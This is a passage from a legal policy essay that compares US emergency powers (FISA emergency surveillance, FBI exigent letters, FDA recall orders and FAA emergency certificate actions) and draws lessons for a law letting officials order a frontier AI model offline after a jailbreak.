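In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Congress extended both limits to 72 hours. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2883, the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2001) gives the reasons. Applications were long and complicated, agents in the field had to check each sworn statement for accuracy, and both the Attorney General and the FBI director or a similar official had to sign. Requests were also likely to arrive during a larger emergency that needed both officials' attention. The report compared FISA with the law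 on criminal wiretaps, which allowed 48 hours, counted only from the start of the interception.

Most of these reasons concern the government's convenience, but the need to check the facts is a good reason. A judge who gets a rushed application after a day may be in a worse position than one who gets an accurate application after three. The Supreme Court raised the same concern about haste in *Mallen*.

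The Bush administration still considered the longer limit inadequate. After September 11, the President secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without going to the surveillance court. Gonzales (2006), then Attorney General, defended the programme to the Senate in *Statement of Alberto R. Gonzales*. The President renewed it about every 45 days without a judge's approval, a clear case of serial renewal. The administration argued that FISA's emergency procedure was too slow for this purpose, because the Attorney General had to be satisfied in advance that the court would approve each case.

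In 2008 Congress extended the limit again, to seven days, to make the emergency power more practical. The time officials could act without a judge's approval had grown sevenfold in thirty years. The surveillance still stops by default when that time ends, because Congress left that rule unchanged. Seven days is only half the initial limit on a restraining order issued without notice under Rule 65.

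### How often officials used it

Officials rarely used the power before the attacks of September 2001. Earlier attorneys general had authorised 47 emergency searches in about 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. In March 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the government had made more than 1,000 FISA applications in 2002, including 170 emergency ones. The Los Angeles Times article and Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout* both took the 170 to cover the whole period since the attacks. On either reading, emergency authorisations rose from about two a year to more than a hundred.

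Surveillance as a whole grew much more slowly. The court approved just over 900 wiretaps in 2001 and more than 2,000 in 2005, according to a Justice Department report to Congress cited by The Washington Times (2006). By Ashcroft's figures, about one application in six was an emergency in 2002. Part of the increase in emergency surveillance therefore probably came from investigators using the emergency route for cases they would once have taken to a judge first.

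That does not necessarily mean the cases were weaker. The country had just suffered a terrorist attack and feared another, and the new 72-hour limit had made the emergency route much easier to use. The Los Angeles Times reported that the court almost always approved the emergency requests, which suggests that they met the usual standard, assuming the court would have noticed if they hadn't. Critics at the American Civil Liberties Union and elsewhere worried that investigators were treating ordinary crimes as national security cases. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the "bare numbers cry out for further scrutiny", and he was right that a count of authorisations cannot show whether the cases were weaker.

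In 2003 the Justice Department only had to publish how many applications it made and how many the court approved. The U.S. Code now also requires it to report how many times it used emergency surveillance and how many of those uses the court later approved or refused. This safeguard takes little work, and it is useful because a rising share of refusals would be an early sign that officials were using the power on weaker cases.

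### Exigent letters

During the same years, the FBI was getting telephone records with a much looser kind of emergency request. It usually obtained these records with national security letters, written demands that senior FBI officials can issue without court approval. The FBI sent more than 9,000 of them in 2005, according to The Washington Times. The law also let phone companies hand over records voluntarily in certain emergencies. Some FBI staff used neither route and instead sent "exigent letters", which asked for records at once because of an emergency and stated that prosecutors had already received a request for a subpoena.

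The Justice Department's Inspector General, Glenn Fine, first reported on the practice in March 2007, counting 739 letters covering about 3,000 telephone numbers. His office's fuller investigation, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), counted at least 722 letters, covering more than 2,000 numbers, issued between March 2003 and November 2006. Fine summarised the findings for a House committee in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010).

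The practice began in New York during the investigation of the September 11 attacks. A phone company's fraud analyst worked in the FBI's office there and supplied records in response to grand jury subpoenas. Agents then began sending letters that promised a subpoena later, so that they could get the records sooner. In 2003 some of the New York staff helped set up a new unit at FBI headquarters and brought the practice with them. Employees of three phone companies moved into the unit's offices, where they could search their companies' databases on request.

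Many of the letters did not concern an emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. When investigators asked FBI staff why they had signed statements they knew were untrue, some said they had inherited the practice and others said they thought someone else had approved it. No supervisor or lawyer had to review the letters, and phone company employees sometimes drafted them for the FBI to sign.

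After a while, FBI staff often made requests without a letter. They asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes, and sometimes the phone companies' employees let them look at the screen. One senior official compared it to "having the ATM in your living room". The FBI also obtained reporters' phone records without the Attorney General's approval, and kept one set in a database for more than three years. The requests began with the September 11 hijackers and expanded to weaker cases, including investigations of leaks to the press.

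FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. They later had the wording revised but approved the letters' continued use. In 2006, after Fine's office began asking questions, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover earlier requests, some more than three years old. The law did not permit retroactive approval, and the FBI did not disclose in any of the 11 letters that it already had the records. The practice ended only after the first report appeared in March 2007. The FBI eventually deleted the records for nearly 20% of the numbers in the exigent and blanket letters.

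| Part | FISA emergency surveillance | Exigent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgency, plus the facts needed for an ordinary order | A claimed emergency, often false |
| Decision-maker | The Attorney General | Staff of one FBI unit |
| Review deadline | Seven days | None; a subpoena would follow in due course |
| Reviewer | A judge, whom the Attorney General notifies at the start | Nobody, until the Inspector General investigated |
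| Evidence the reviewer sees | A full application | Almost no written reasons |
| Default outcome | The surveillance stops | The FBI keeps the records |
| Remedy for a wrong order | A ban on using the material | Deletion of some records, years later |
| Expiry | Seven days at most | None |

FISA's emergency procedure and the FBI's exigent letters both let officials act first and complete the legal steps afterwards. Under FISA, a judge already knows about the surveillance, and it stops if the government doesn't submit its application. With exigent letters, no outside party was expecting the subpoena and the FBI faced no consequence for failing to send it, so it built up a large backlog of requests with no legal process behind them.

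The comparison is not perfectly fair, because phone records are less intrusive than recorded conversations, and an FBI unit handling urgent requests every day was always likely to be more careless than an Attorney General signing a few each week. Fine also blamed poor training and the FBI's close relationship with the phone companies, and he acknowledged that the FBI used some of the letters to evaluate very serious threats. Even so, an agency under that much pressure especially needs a deadline with consequences.

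### A court that hears one side

FISA's protections depend on the surveillance court noticing a bad application. The court hears only from the government, because a suspect who knew about a wiretap would stop talking, and the target usually never learns of an approval. Judges decide for themselves whether there is probable cause. But a judge can reject officials' certification that they are seeking foreign intelligence only if the target is a citizen or permanent resident and the certification is clearly wrong. The government can appeal a refusal.

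Defendants who face evidence from the surveillance at a later trial get notice and can ask the trial court to exclude it. Under the U.S. Code, however, if the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines the application in private, without the defendant. This makes the later challenge largely one-sided, like the original hearing.

The court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012, according to the Justice Department's annual reports, and critics often point to this approval rate. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, replied in 2013 that the reports counted only final applications and left out those the government had changed or withdrawn after the court raised concerns. When the court kept its own count for three months that year, 24.4% of the matters before it involved substantive changes resulting from its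 questions or actions. More detailed figures from the federal courts support Walton. In 2017 judges modified 391 of 1,614 applications, refused 50 in part and refused 26 entirely.

This is a good answer to the charge that judges sign whatever they receive, but a weaker one to the worry that they receive incomplete information, since a judge can only question what is in the application. In 2002 the court publicly described inaccuracies in two groups of cases. Kris told the Senate that the court had learned of them "only because we brought them to its attention". He traced many such errors to the way the FBI prepared applications, with one agent conducting the investigation and another swearing to the facts.

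The same weakness remained 17 years later. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Inspector General, reported on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved an initial order in October 2016 and three renewals. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had given that agency information about his past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the agency.

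None of this was emergency surveillance. The FBI had weeks or months to prepare, senior officials signed every application, and four different judges approved them. If those judges could not detect the omissions, a judge with only a few days to consider an emergency application would be unlikely to do better.

In 2015 Congress required the court to choose at least five outside advisers with suitable expertise, and to appoint one when a case raised a new or significant question of law, unless the court found that inappropriate. These advisers offer a second view of the law but do not routinely check the facts in each application, so they would probably not have found the problems in Page's case, which were mostly factual. In 2024 Congress told the Attorney General to issue procedures for checking applications against the case files. It also required the judge who issued an order against a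 citizen or permanent resident to decide on any extension, where practicable. That rule makes repeated renewal a little harder, because a judge who remembers the original claims can ask whether months of surveillance have confirmed them.

### What an AI shutdown law could borrow

The easiest part of FISA to copy would be its default, under which an emergency order expires unless a judge approves it. If Lutnick's order of 12 June had expired after seven days without a judge's approval, Fable 5 could have returned on 19 June, 11 days before Lutnick withdrew the controls. To keep the order in force, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in writing what the jailbreak made possible and why it justified a worldwide shutdown. A week seems short for testing a frontier model, but the Justice Department prepares long and complicated applications in that time. Congress extended FISA's original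 24-hour deadline twice, eventually to seven days, which suggests that lawmakers should start with a deadline officials can meet.

Notifying a judge at the start would also be worth copying. It takes a phone call, doesn't delay the order, and creates a record of when the government acted. If officials had to give their reasons on that call, they would find it harder to change those reasons later, when the public accounts conflict.

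FISA defines whom the government may monitor, and its emergency procedure relies on that definition. The same approach is harder to apply to AI because Congress has not defined how dangerous a model must be before the government may order it offline. Without that standard, a judge reviewing a shutdown after seven days would mostly be checking that officials had filed their papers on time.

A shutdown also has no equivalent of FISA's ban on using evidence from unapproved surveillance. A court can later keep that information out of a trial, but compensation could only partly make up for the sales lost and work interrupted by a shutdown. If a judge never approved the order, lawmakers could perhaps also cancel any promises the developer had made to get its model back, such as those Anthropic made. This rule would take away what the government gained from the shutdown, much as FISA does with unapproved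 surveillance.

The court's one-sided hearings are the part of FISA review least worth copying. They exist because surveillance has to stay secret from its target, whereas a developer knows about a shutdown as soon as the order arrives. The developer can answer the government's evidence within days, and it knows its own model better than an outside adviser would. Some evidence may be classified, but the developer's lawyers and engineers could examine it if they had security clearances.

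Publicity makes a shutdown harder to abuse in some ways. Millions of users notice when a chatbot disappears, while hardly anyone outside the FBI and three phone companies knew about the exigent letters. But officials can avoid both publicity and review by asking a developer to hold a model back, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An AI developer has more reason to resist than the phone companies did, because it would be giving up its own revenue rather than its customers' records, but it also has more to fear from refusing. A shutdown law with a strict seven-day limit might make such requests more common unless it required officials to put them in writing and report them to the same judge.

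## Emergency recalls by the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has emergency powers over medical devices and food, but it seldom issues an order because companies usually recall dangerous products themselves when the agency asks. When the FDA does use these powers, it first orders the company to stop selling the product. It can order a recall of what the company has already sold only after offering a hearing.

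### Devices: a hearing within ten days

Congress added the device power in 1990. The steps come from the U.S. Code's *§ 360h. Notification and other remedies* and from the FDA's own rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority*:

1. The FDA finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause death or serious harm to health. Its rules define this as more likely than not. Temporary, reversible injuries don't count unless they threaten life.
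2. After giving the company a chance to discuss the problem, the FDA orders it to stop distributing the device at once and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The order must state the FDA's grounds.
3. The company can have an informal hearing within 10 days of the order.
4. The FDA cancels the order if the grounds for it are inadequate. Otherwise it can keep or change the order, or amend it to require a recall.

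The process takes longer in practice than the statute suggests. The FDA's rules count only working days, so ten days become two weeks, and officials have another 15 working days after the hearing to announce a decision. The stop order stays in force for those five weeks. A company may have as little as three working days to ask for a hearing, and if it misses the deadline, the FDA will generally order a recall. A company that does nothing is therefore worse off, whereas under FISA the government loses if nobody acts.

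Congress also barred the FDA from ordering a company to take devices back from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in use. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, officials have let some patients with no alternative keep using a device under a stop order, with precautions.

### Food: a hearing within two days

The food power dates from 2011 and works faster. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated (usually meaning contaminated) or lacks a required allergen warning. It must also find that the food will cause serious harm or death to people or animals. It must then give the company a chance to stop sales and recall the food voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the FDA can order it to stop distribution, and must offer it a hearing within two days. Only the Commissioner,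 who heads the agency, can order a recall or cancel one.

The 2021 version of the FDA manual sets short deadlines for emergency recalls. The company has two working days to respond to the first letter. If it refuses, a deputy commissioner signs the stop order, ideally by 9 a.m., and the company has 24 hours to ask for a hearing. The hearing starts the next day. The presiding officer then has 24 hours to draft a decision, and the Commissioner should decide within 24 hours of receiving the record.

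Officials can keep to such a timetable because they prepare the case before they formally contact the company. They need a written evaluation of the health hazard, signed expert memos, and laboratory results that are either final or clearly marked as preliminary. The company gets the main evidence with the first letter. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline.

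Congress has since given the FDA similar powers over cosmetics. The law, as published by FindLaw, provides for a hearing within ten days on whether the evidence is adequate.

### Who hears the case

Every hearing takes place inside the FDA, but the food procedure is more independent than the device procedure. For a device, the compliance director of the FDA's device centre signs the stop order, and the same centre chooses the hearing officer. A company can ask for a written review instead of a hearing, but the official who issued the order decides the review.

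In a food recall hearing, the presiding officer must have had no part in earlier decisions on the case or in conference calls about it. The officer gets advice from a scientist who has not worked on the case and stays apart from the staff presenting it. Both sides can question witnesses, and an outside service records the hearing. These useful protections require only a few extra people. However, the office that coordinates the FDA's case also picks the presiding officer, and the Commissioner, whose agency has already told the company that its food is dangerous, makes the final decision.

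A company that loses at the FDA's internal hearing can argue in court that the decision was arbitrary, a challenge that Congress has barred for export controls. But the internal hearing is likely to be the only one held within days.

### The kratom order

The FDA issued its first mandatory food recall order in April 2018, for products containing kratom. Kratom is a Southeast Asian plant that acts on the same brain receptors as morphine, and Americans buy it as powder or capsules. A salmonella outbreak that spring spread across 35 states. Investigators asked 55 of the infected people whether they had taken kratom, and 40 had, according to HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018).

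Oregon health officials found salmonella in two samples from Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Las Vegas company, and the FDA found it in four more. The company refused to show investigators its records, and its employees would not discuss the findings, according to the FDA's announcement.

| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 30 March | The FDA formally invites Triangle to recall its kratom products |
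| Saturday 31 March | Triangle has not complied, so the FDA orders it to stop distribution and offers a hearing |
| Monday 2 April | Triangle has not asked for a hearing, and Commissioner Scott Gottlieb orders a recall |
| Tuesday 3 April | The FDA announces the order |
| Friday 20 April | State officials can read an FDA notice that Triangle has agreed to comply but has not begun |

The procedure took three days, over the Easter weekend. Under the 2021 manual, Triangle would have had two working days to answer the first letter, so FDA could not have issued the stop order on Saturday. The company did have legal help by Monday, since FDA sent its *Amended Order* (2018) to one lawyer in New York and a copy to another in Las Vegas.

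A hearing could have examined several aspects of the order. The salmonella strains in Triangle's products did not match those in the outbreak. The order covered all the company's powdered kratom, including products nobody had tested, and by 13 April the FDA (2018) was listing 26 products under seven brand names. Most people recover from salmonella without treatment, although the FDA said that this outbreak was putting unusually many people in hospital. The agency also wanted kratom off the market, but Gottlieb said it was pursuing that concern "separately" and that the order concerned only the contamination. An agency that opposes a whole class of product has a reason to stretch an emergency power. The FDA's six positive tests are reassuring on that point, but no presiding officer ever examined them.

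The order was also hard to enforce. Defying it is illegal and can lead to fees and fines (Kaur and Ellison, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, 2018). Yet Triangle had still not handed over its distribution records, according to the notice to state officials reproduced in CIFOR's *Important FDA Information* (2018). In the meantime, the FDA asked the states to get shops to stop selling the products.

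### Phenformin and the meaning of "imminent"

An older emergency power in drug law lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must make this decision personally and then offer an expedited hearing, for which the law sets no deadline. Joseph Califano was the first secretary to use this power, in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes pill. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it.

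Califano suspended the drug after months of review. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended removing it in October 1976. In April 1977 a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned him to suspend it. In May the FDA began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing a drug and held a public hearing on the petition. Califano signed the suspension on 25 July, 94 days after the petition, and allowed another 90 days for general sales to end. A small number of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks could still get the drug.

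Seven doctors and six patients sued in *Forsham v. Califano*, arguing that a danger officials had known about for so long could not be imminent. The trial judge, Corcoran, declined in his ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, to limit the emergency power to crises. He considered it enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the ordinary procedure. The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 people a month and that ordinary withdrawal would take 6 to 12 months.

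Corcoran refused a preliminary injunction on 21 October 1977, two days before general sales were due to end. He assumed without deciding that the FDA's estimates were correct, asked only whether Califano's decision had a rational connection to the facts, and left the remaining factual disputes for later. The plaintiffs had waited until 29 August to sue, and the court ruled 53 days after that. Because the phase-out was long, they got a ruling before the order took full effect, which few AI developers facing an emergency order could expect.

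Corcoran's test is sensible because it compares the danger with the delay that the emergency power is meant to avoid. But the slower the ordinary procedure, the more dangers count as imminent, so an agency could widen its emergency power by neglecting that procedure. The United States has no ordinary procedure for withdrawing an AI model, so almost any serious risk could pass the test.

The phenformin estimates later helped a health secretary decide against using the power in a weaker case. In the 1980s the Health Research Group asked Margaret Heckler to ban two painkillers, phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, as imminent hazards. The FDA estimated that they killed 16 in every million users by causing two blood disorders. Heckler compared this with about 20 per million for penicillin and 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin, according to the Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone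 Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*. She refused the ban and asked for stronger warnings on the labels. Heckler could compare the drugs with phenformin because Califano had published his numbers, whereas Lutnick's June 2026 order set no such benchmark for later cases.

### How often the FDA issues orders

Companies reported 1,557 food recalls to the FDA between October 2012 and early May 2015. In that time the agency started the mandatory recall process twice and issued no orders. In February 2013 it wrote to Kasel Associates Industries about pet treats with salmonella, and in November to USPlabs about OxyElite Pro, a dietary supplement linked to liver illness. Both companies then recalled their products, as Kaur and Ellison report. Triangle was the third company to get such a letter and the first to refuse. The FDA's power to order recalls of medical devices is older but also "rarely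 used", according to Medtech Insight's *FDA's Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action*.

In *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process* (2017), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, reviewed 30 of the 1,557 recalls to see how well this mostly voluntary system worked. Auditors chose recalls with warning signs, such as a slow start or wide distribution, and the FDA considered all 30 among its most complex. The results are therefore weak evidence about the average recall.

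In these 30 cases, companies took a median of 29 days and an average of 57 to begin a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. Two companies acted before the FDA knew. At the other extreme, Nutrex Research took 303 days after a warning letter to recall a supplement containing an ingredient that the FDA considered unlawful, and it gave away free samples for more than eight months of that time. nSpired Natural Foods agreed to recall nut butter contaminated with salmonella 161 days after the FDA learned of the contamination, and at least 14 people became ill.

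The FDA was slow as well. It cannot start the mandatory process until its scientists have evaluated the health hazard. In 12 recalls, they finished a new evaluation only after the company had begun its recall, a median of 111 days after the FDA first learned of the hazard. Staff also disagreed about how much evidence a mandatory recall required. Some thought a "reasonable probability" of serious harm required "water tight" evidence, while others would have accepted less. The interim procedures the FDA had been using since December 2012 did not list what staff should consider. The inspector general recommended fixed timeframes, and the FDA agreed that it needed to ensure prompt recalls.

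### A well-confined power, or a threat nobody reviews?

The small number of orders could mean that the FDA uses its power only when it has to, and there is good evidence for this. The agency has to assemble its case before it sends a letter, and some of its staff demanded more proof than the law requires. Companies also have their own reasons to recall contaminated food, including lawsuits and their reputation. The inspector general criticized the FDA for acting too late, which is the opposite of extending the power to weaker cases. The criticism is also a reminder that officials can hurt people by being too cautious with an emergency power.

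Companies may recall a product because they know an order is coming. USPlabs began its recall three days after receiving the FDA's letter. Since the FDA never issued an order, there was no hearing, and nobody outside the agency had to decide whether its evidence met the legal standard. USPlabs may well have deserved the letter, but a company with a safe product and little money could recall its product just as quickly.

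A 2025 vaccine case suggests how strongly the FDA can press companies to comply with voluntary requests. The agency asked the maker of Ixchiq, one of two chikungunya vaccines on the US market, to suspend distribution voluntarily. The company had given no sign by 21 August that it would, and the FDA suspended the vaccine's licence the next day. It had approved new safety warnings for the vaccine only weeks before. Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025), an analysis by a law firm that advises drug companies, argues that sudden suspensions give the agency "formidable negotiation leverage". The FDA's rules on suspending vaccine licences don't directly provide for a hearing. The firm expects court challenges if the FDA does this regularly, which is plausible, but knowing what happened to Ixchiq may also make other companies more likely to comply.

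The inspector general's cases help reconcile the two readings. Informal pressure was often weak. Nutrex, for example, ignored a warning letter for ten months. The formal letter that precedes an order worked much better, and two of the first three companies to receive one gave in. Three cases are not many, but it seems likely that the power is well confined and that companies also comply under threat once the FDA invokes it.

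Congress dealt with part of this problem by requiring the FDA to report its formal letters as well as its orders. Each year the agency has to tell two committees how many companies it formally invited to recall a food, how many refused, and whether in any case no test had confirmed the contamination. The FDA's database also marks recalls that followed a formal letter, and the public notice has to mention the letter. But an official can still suggest a recall by phone without formally requesting one, and if the company agrees, the FDA records the recall as the company's own decision.

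Counting the letters also doesn't test the evidence behind them. A better rule would let a company comply at once and still get a hearing that ends in a written finding. Honest companies could then find out whether a safety request was justified without defying it. The same rule could cover requests to AI developers, such as the one that preceded the limited release of GPT-5.6.

### The two steps applied to a model

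An AI version of the FDA's procedure might begin with a letter that gives the developer the test results and a day or two to fix the flaw. If the developer refused or failed, officials could order it to pause new access. A hearing would follow within days, and officials could order the developer to withdraw the model only after that hearing.

If new access were paused, existing customers would keep the model but nobody new could sign up. That would suit a concern about who is getting a model, like the officials' concern about Mythos 5 and its foreign partners. It would do little about a jailbreak that any of Fable 5's existing users could try. The FDA's first order for devices stops sales and also tells hospitals to stop using the product. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be to block the dangerous kind of request or, if that were impossible, to switch the model off for everyone until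 the hearing.

A developer can restore a hosted model almost immediately. Fable 5 came back the day after Lutnick lifted the controls, whereas the FDA manual allows up to three months to complete a mandatory device recall. A mistaken pause therefore does less harm to an AI developer than to a device maker, which is a fair argument for letting officials order one quickly. But it also gives them an excuse to order one on weak evidence, and customers who switch to a competitor during the pause may not return.

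A food recall retrieves goods that a stop order leaves on the shelves. Once a developer has switched off a hosted model for everyone, there is nothing left to retrieve, so the hearing would instead have to decide how long the model stays off and what the developer must do to bring it back. That makes a firm time limit on the stop order more important for a model than for food.

A released model is more like a device in a patient's home, because the government could order the developer to warn users but could not recall their copies.

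The FDA's standard of proof would also need to change. A device order requires serious harm to be more likely than not. A model that raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from one in a million to one in a thousand would fall far short of this standard, though most people would want someone to act. Under Corcoran's test, officials consider what harm is likely before the ordinary procedure can finish. This test is easier to adapt to such risks because officials can weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability. But even for phenformin, where officials had hospital records and experience from several countries, the highest estimate of deaths was 15 times the lowest. Estimates for a new AI model would probably be much less certain, so a reviewer would need to see the tests and assumptions behind them.

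Exceptions are easier to apply to AI. Califano kept phenformin available to patients who needed it, and Lutnick similarly, though only eventually, let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again. An AI law could let officials include such exceptions in the first order, so that hospitals or security teams that depend on a model don't have to wait two weeks for them.

The food procedure's separate hearing team may be harder to copy. The government would need two groups of people who can test a frontier model, one to make its case and another to advise the presiding officer, and it may struggle to hire enough of them. Outside experts with security clearances could serve as the second group if officials chose them before an emergency. Under the FDA's statutory ten-day limit for devices, the experts would have had to be ready for a hearing on Fable 5 by 22 June.

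## How emergency suspensions were narrowed in aviation and drug control

The FDA seldom issues emergency orders, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued hundreds a year in the 1990s. The FAA certifies American pilots, mechanics and airlines, and can ground any of them immediately. Pilots complained that many of these orders had nothing to do with an emergency, and drug distributors later said much the same about the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Congress responded in aviation by giving a separate agency five days to decide whether an emergency existed. In drug control, it made the standard for issuing a suspension stricter but did not change how suspensions were reviewed.

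### Bob Hoover's medical certificate

A pilot needs both a pilot certificate and a medical one. The FAA can suspend or revoke either, and the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency. Under *49 USC 44709*, an appeal normally puts the order on hold, so the pilot can keep flying until the Board rules. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately and the pilot cannot fly during the appeal.

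FAA inspectors watched Bob Hoover, a famous air show pilot, perform in Oklahoma City in 1992. Two months later they reported that his flying was badly flawed and that he looked "frail". He took a medical examination that December at the FAA's request, and the doctors, including a psychiatrist the FAA had appointed, found him fit. The FAA grounded him in April 1993 anyway. Doctors at UCLA then found him fit too, while two at Georgetown backed the FAA without examining him. The agency returned his certificate, then revoked it again in December 1993. This account comes from AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, a 2000 article that is very critical of the FAA, but the months between the inspectors' report and the grounding alone make it hard to see what the emergency was.

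By October 1995 Hoover had a medical certificate again, though only a "special issuance", which the FAA can give to pilots who do not meet the ordinary medical standards. This suggests that the FAA could have found some arrangement short of grounding him. It doesn't prove that the revocation was wrong, though many pilots took it as an admission of that, as the interviewer told FAA officials in AVweb's *The FAA's Anthony J. Broderick Talks About the Bob Hoover Affair* (1995).

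At the time, the Board had 60 days to decide whether a pilot deserved to lose a certificate, but only a court could decide whether the FAA had needed to act so suddenly. In the Eighth Circuit's *Excalibur Aviation v. FAA*, a company waited more than a month to challenge the FAA's declaration of an emergency. The court refused to suspend the order and later dismissed the case as moot, adding that 60 days was ample time to ask for a stay. Doug Carr of the National Business Aviation Association said that judges unfamiliar with aviation generally deferred to the FAA on safety (NBAA, 2011).

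### What the auditors counted

Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who took up Hoover's cause, asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, how the FAA was using the power. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) covered every enforcement case the FAA closed in the fiscal years 1990 to 1997. Of 137,506 cases, 3,742 (about 3%) began with an emergency order. Most enforcement cases end in something like a warning letter. But among the more serious cases, in which the FAA tried to suspend or revoke a certificate, the share that began with an emergency order was much higher and rising.

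| Fiscal year | Cases against a certificate | Begun by emergency order | Share | Emergency revocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3,126 | 322 | 10% | 184 |
| 1991 | 2,598 | 482 | 19% | 284 |
| 1996 | 2,200 | 573 | 26% | 382 |
| 1997 | 2,209 | 460 | 21% | 298 |

The share rose partly because the FAA began handling more minor cases with warnings, so the remaining cases were more serious on average. But the number of emergency orders also rose, and GAO traced the increase in revocations to a 1990 FAA decision. Several of the agency's regional lawyers said it had previously carried out many revocations without declaring an emergency. From 1990, the FAA expanded the power without any change in the law by generally treating any revocation for lack of qualifications as an emergency, unless the person was unlikely to use the certificate, for example because a pilot was in prison.

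Critics sometimes overstated the trend. In 1997 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association claimed in its *President's Position* that emergency revocations had grown from 6% of all enforcement cases in 1989 to 31% in 1995. According to the auditors' figures, emergency orders of every kind made up under 3% of enforcement cases in 1995 and 23% of cases against certificates.

FAA officials said they were reluctant to issue emergency orders without clear and convincing evidence. The FAA's best support for that claim was the outcomes of the cases, which fit it fairly well. More than three-quarters of the cases led to a suspension or revocation. The FAA dropped 170 because it found no violation or lacked enough evidence, and 52 ended with its action reversed.

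But these results mostly concern whether people had broken the rules, and Hoover's supporters also asked why the FAA could not wait. The auditors' figures on delay were less favorable to the FAA. In half the cases, the FAA took more than 132 days from learning of a violation to issuing its emergency order. It issued only 4% of the orders within ten days, and about one in seven took more than a year. FAA officials replied that inspectors often discover how serious a case is only after investigating it. That is reasonable for falsified maintenance records, which take time to check. Even so, an agency that has let someone fly during a four-month investigation needs a good reason to ground them during a two-month appeal.

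Use of the power also varied by region in ways the FAA could not fully explain. Its Eastern and Western-Pacific offices each issued nearly 200 emergency orders against medical certificates over the eight years. The Southern office, which officials said had the most private and recreational pilots, issued 33. Some of this difference probably comes from local habit rather than from how much danger the pilots posed, since the offices apply the same law.

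### A ruling within five days

Congress passed Inhofe's reform in April 2000, and pilots still call it the Hoover law. It left the FAA free to ground anyone immediately, and added a separate review of the claim that there is an emergency. The statute is in the U.S. Code, and the Board's rules are in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Together they work like this:

1. The pilot or company has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Board to review the emergency. The Board cannot extend this limit.
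2. The FAA has two days to reply in writing.
3. One of the Board's law judges rules within five days of the request, without a hearing. The order stays in force until then.
4. If the judge finds no emergency, the order goes on hold and the pilot can fly until the case is over. If the judge finds one, the order stays in force. Neither side can appeal this ruling to the Board.
5. A full hearing follows within 30 days of the appeal, with witnesses, and the FAA has to prove its case. The Board must decide any further appeal within 60 days of the original one.

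Unlike an FDA hearing, this review takes place outside the agency that issued the order. It also separates two questions that officials tend to treat as one: whether someone has done wrong, and whether the public would be in danger while a tribunal found out. The FAA can lose on the question of danger and still prove the wrongdoing a few weeks later, so a judge who doubts the emergency doesn't have to clear a pilot who may be unfit.

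### Why petitions almost always fail

In the first six months, 24 people asked for the new review and none succeeded. AVweb reports that the judge rejected six requests on procedural grounds and the other 18 on their substance. By the winter of 2002–03 the FAA had won every one of more than 130 reviews, according to a lawyers' newsletter cited in AINonline's *Aviation Lawyer Group Blasts Hoover Law* (2008). In 2012 AOPA's *Fairness to pilots sought in FAA's enforcement process* put the FAA's success rate at "nearly 100 percent".

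These figures all come from critics. Still, the early rulings make it hard to accept that the FAA's success rate was high because the agency, knowing a judge would review each emergency, had stopped declaring weak ones. One pilot, Esser, had allegedly flown 13 paying flights in January 1999 after his medical certificate expired. He had since obtained a new one, and the FAA alleged no later violations, but it revoked his pilot certificate on an emergency basis about 17 months after the flights. Chief Judge William Fowler upheld the emergency, reasoning that the word can also describe "situations of a serious nature, without regard to time sensitivity".

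That reading leaves reviewers almost nothing to decide, because the FAA wouldn't revoke a certificate over a matter it didn't consider serious. It also defeats the reform's main purpose. Inhofe had told the Senate about an airline captain whose emergency revocation rested partly on records from 1979.

The other obstacle is that the judge has to assume the facts in the FAA's order are true. Baird, an aircraft dispatcher at Continental Airlines, temporarily lost her certificate because an audit found gaps in her college's training records. She had sent the FAA certified proof of her training in March 2000 and heard nothing for five months, until the emergency suspension arrived. Fowler called the agency's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order because he had to accept the FAA's assertion that nobody could show she was qualified. The AVweb article reports that when Fowler was asked what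 case could ever succeed, he answered, "It would be hard to think of any".

The Board later softened its approach. Under its first rules, the only question was whether the FAA had abused its discretion. Since 2003, the judge has considered whether suspending the order would probably compromise safety, but still assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true.

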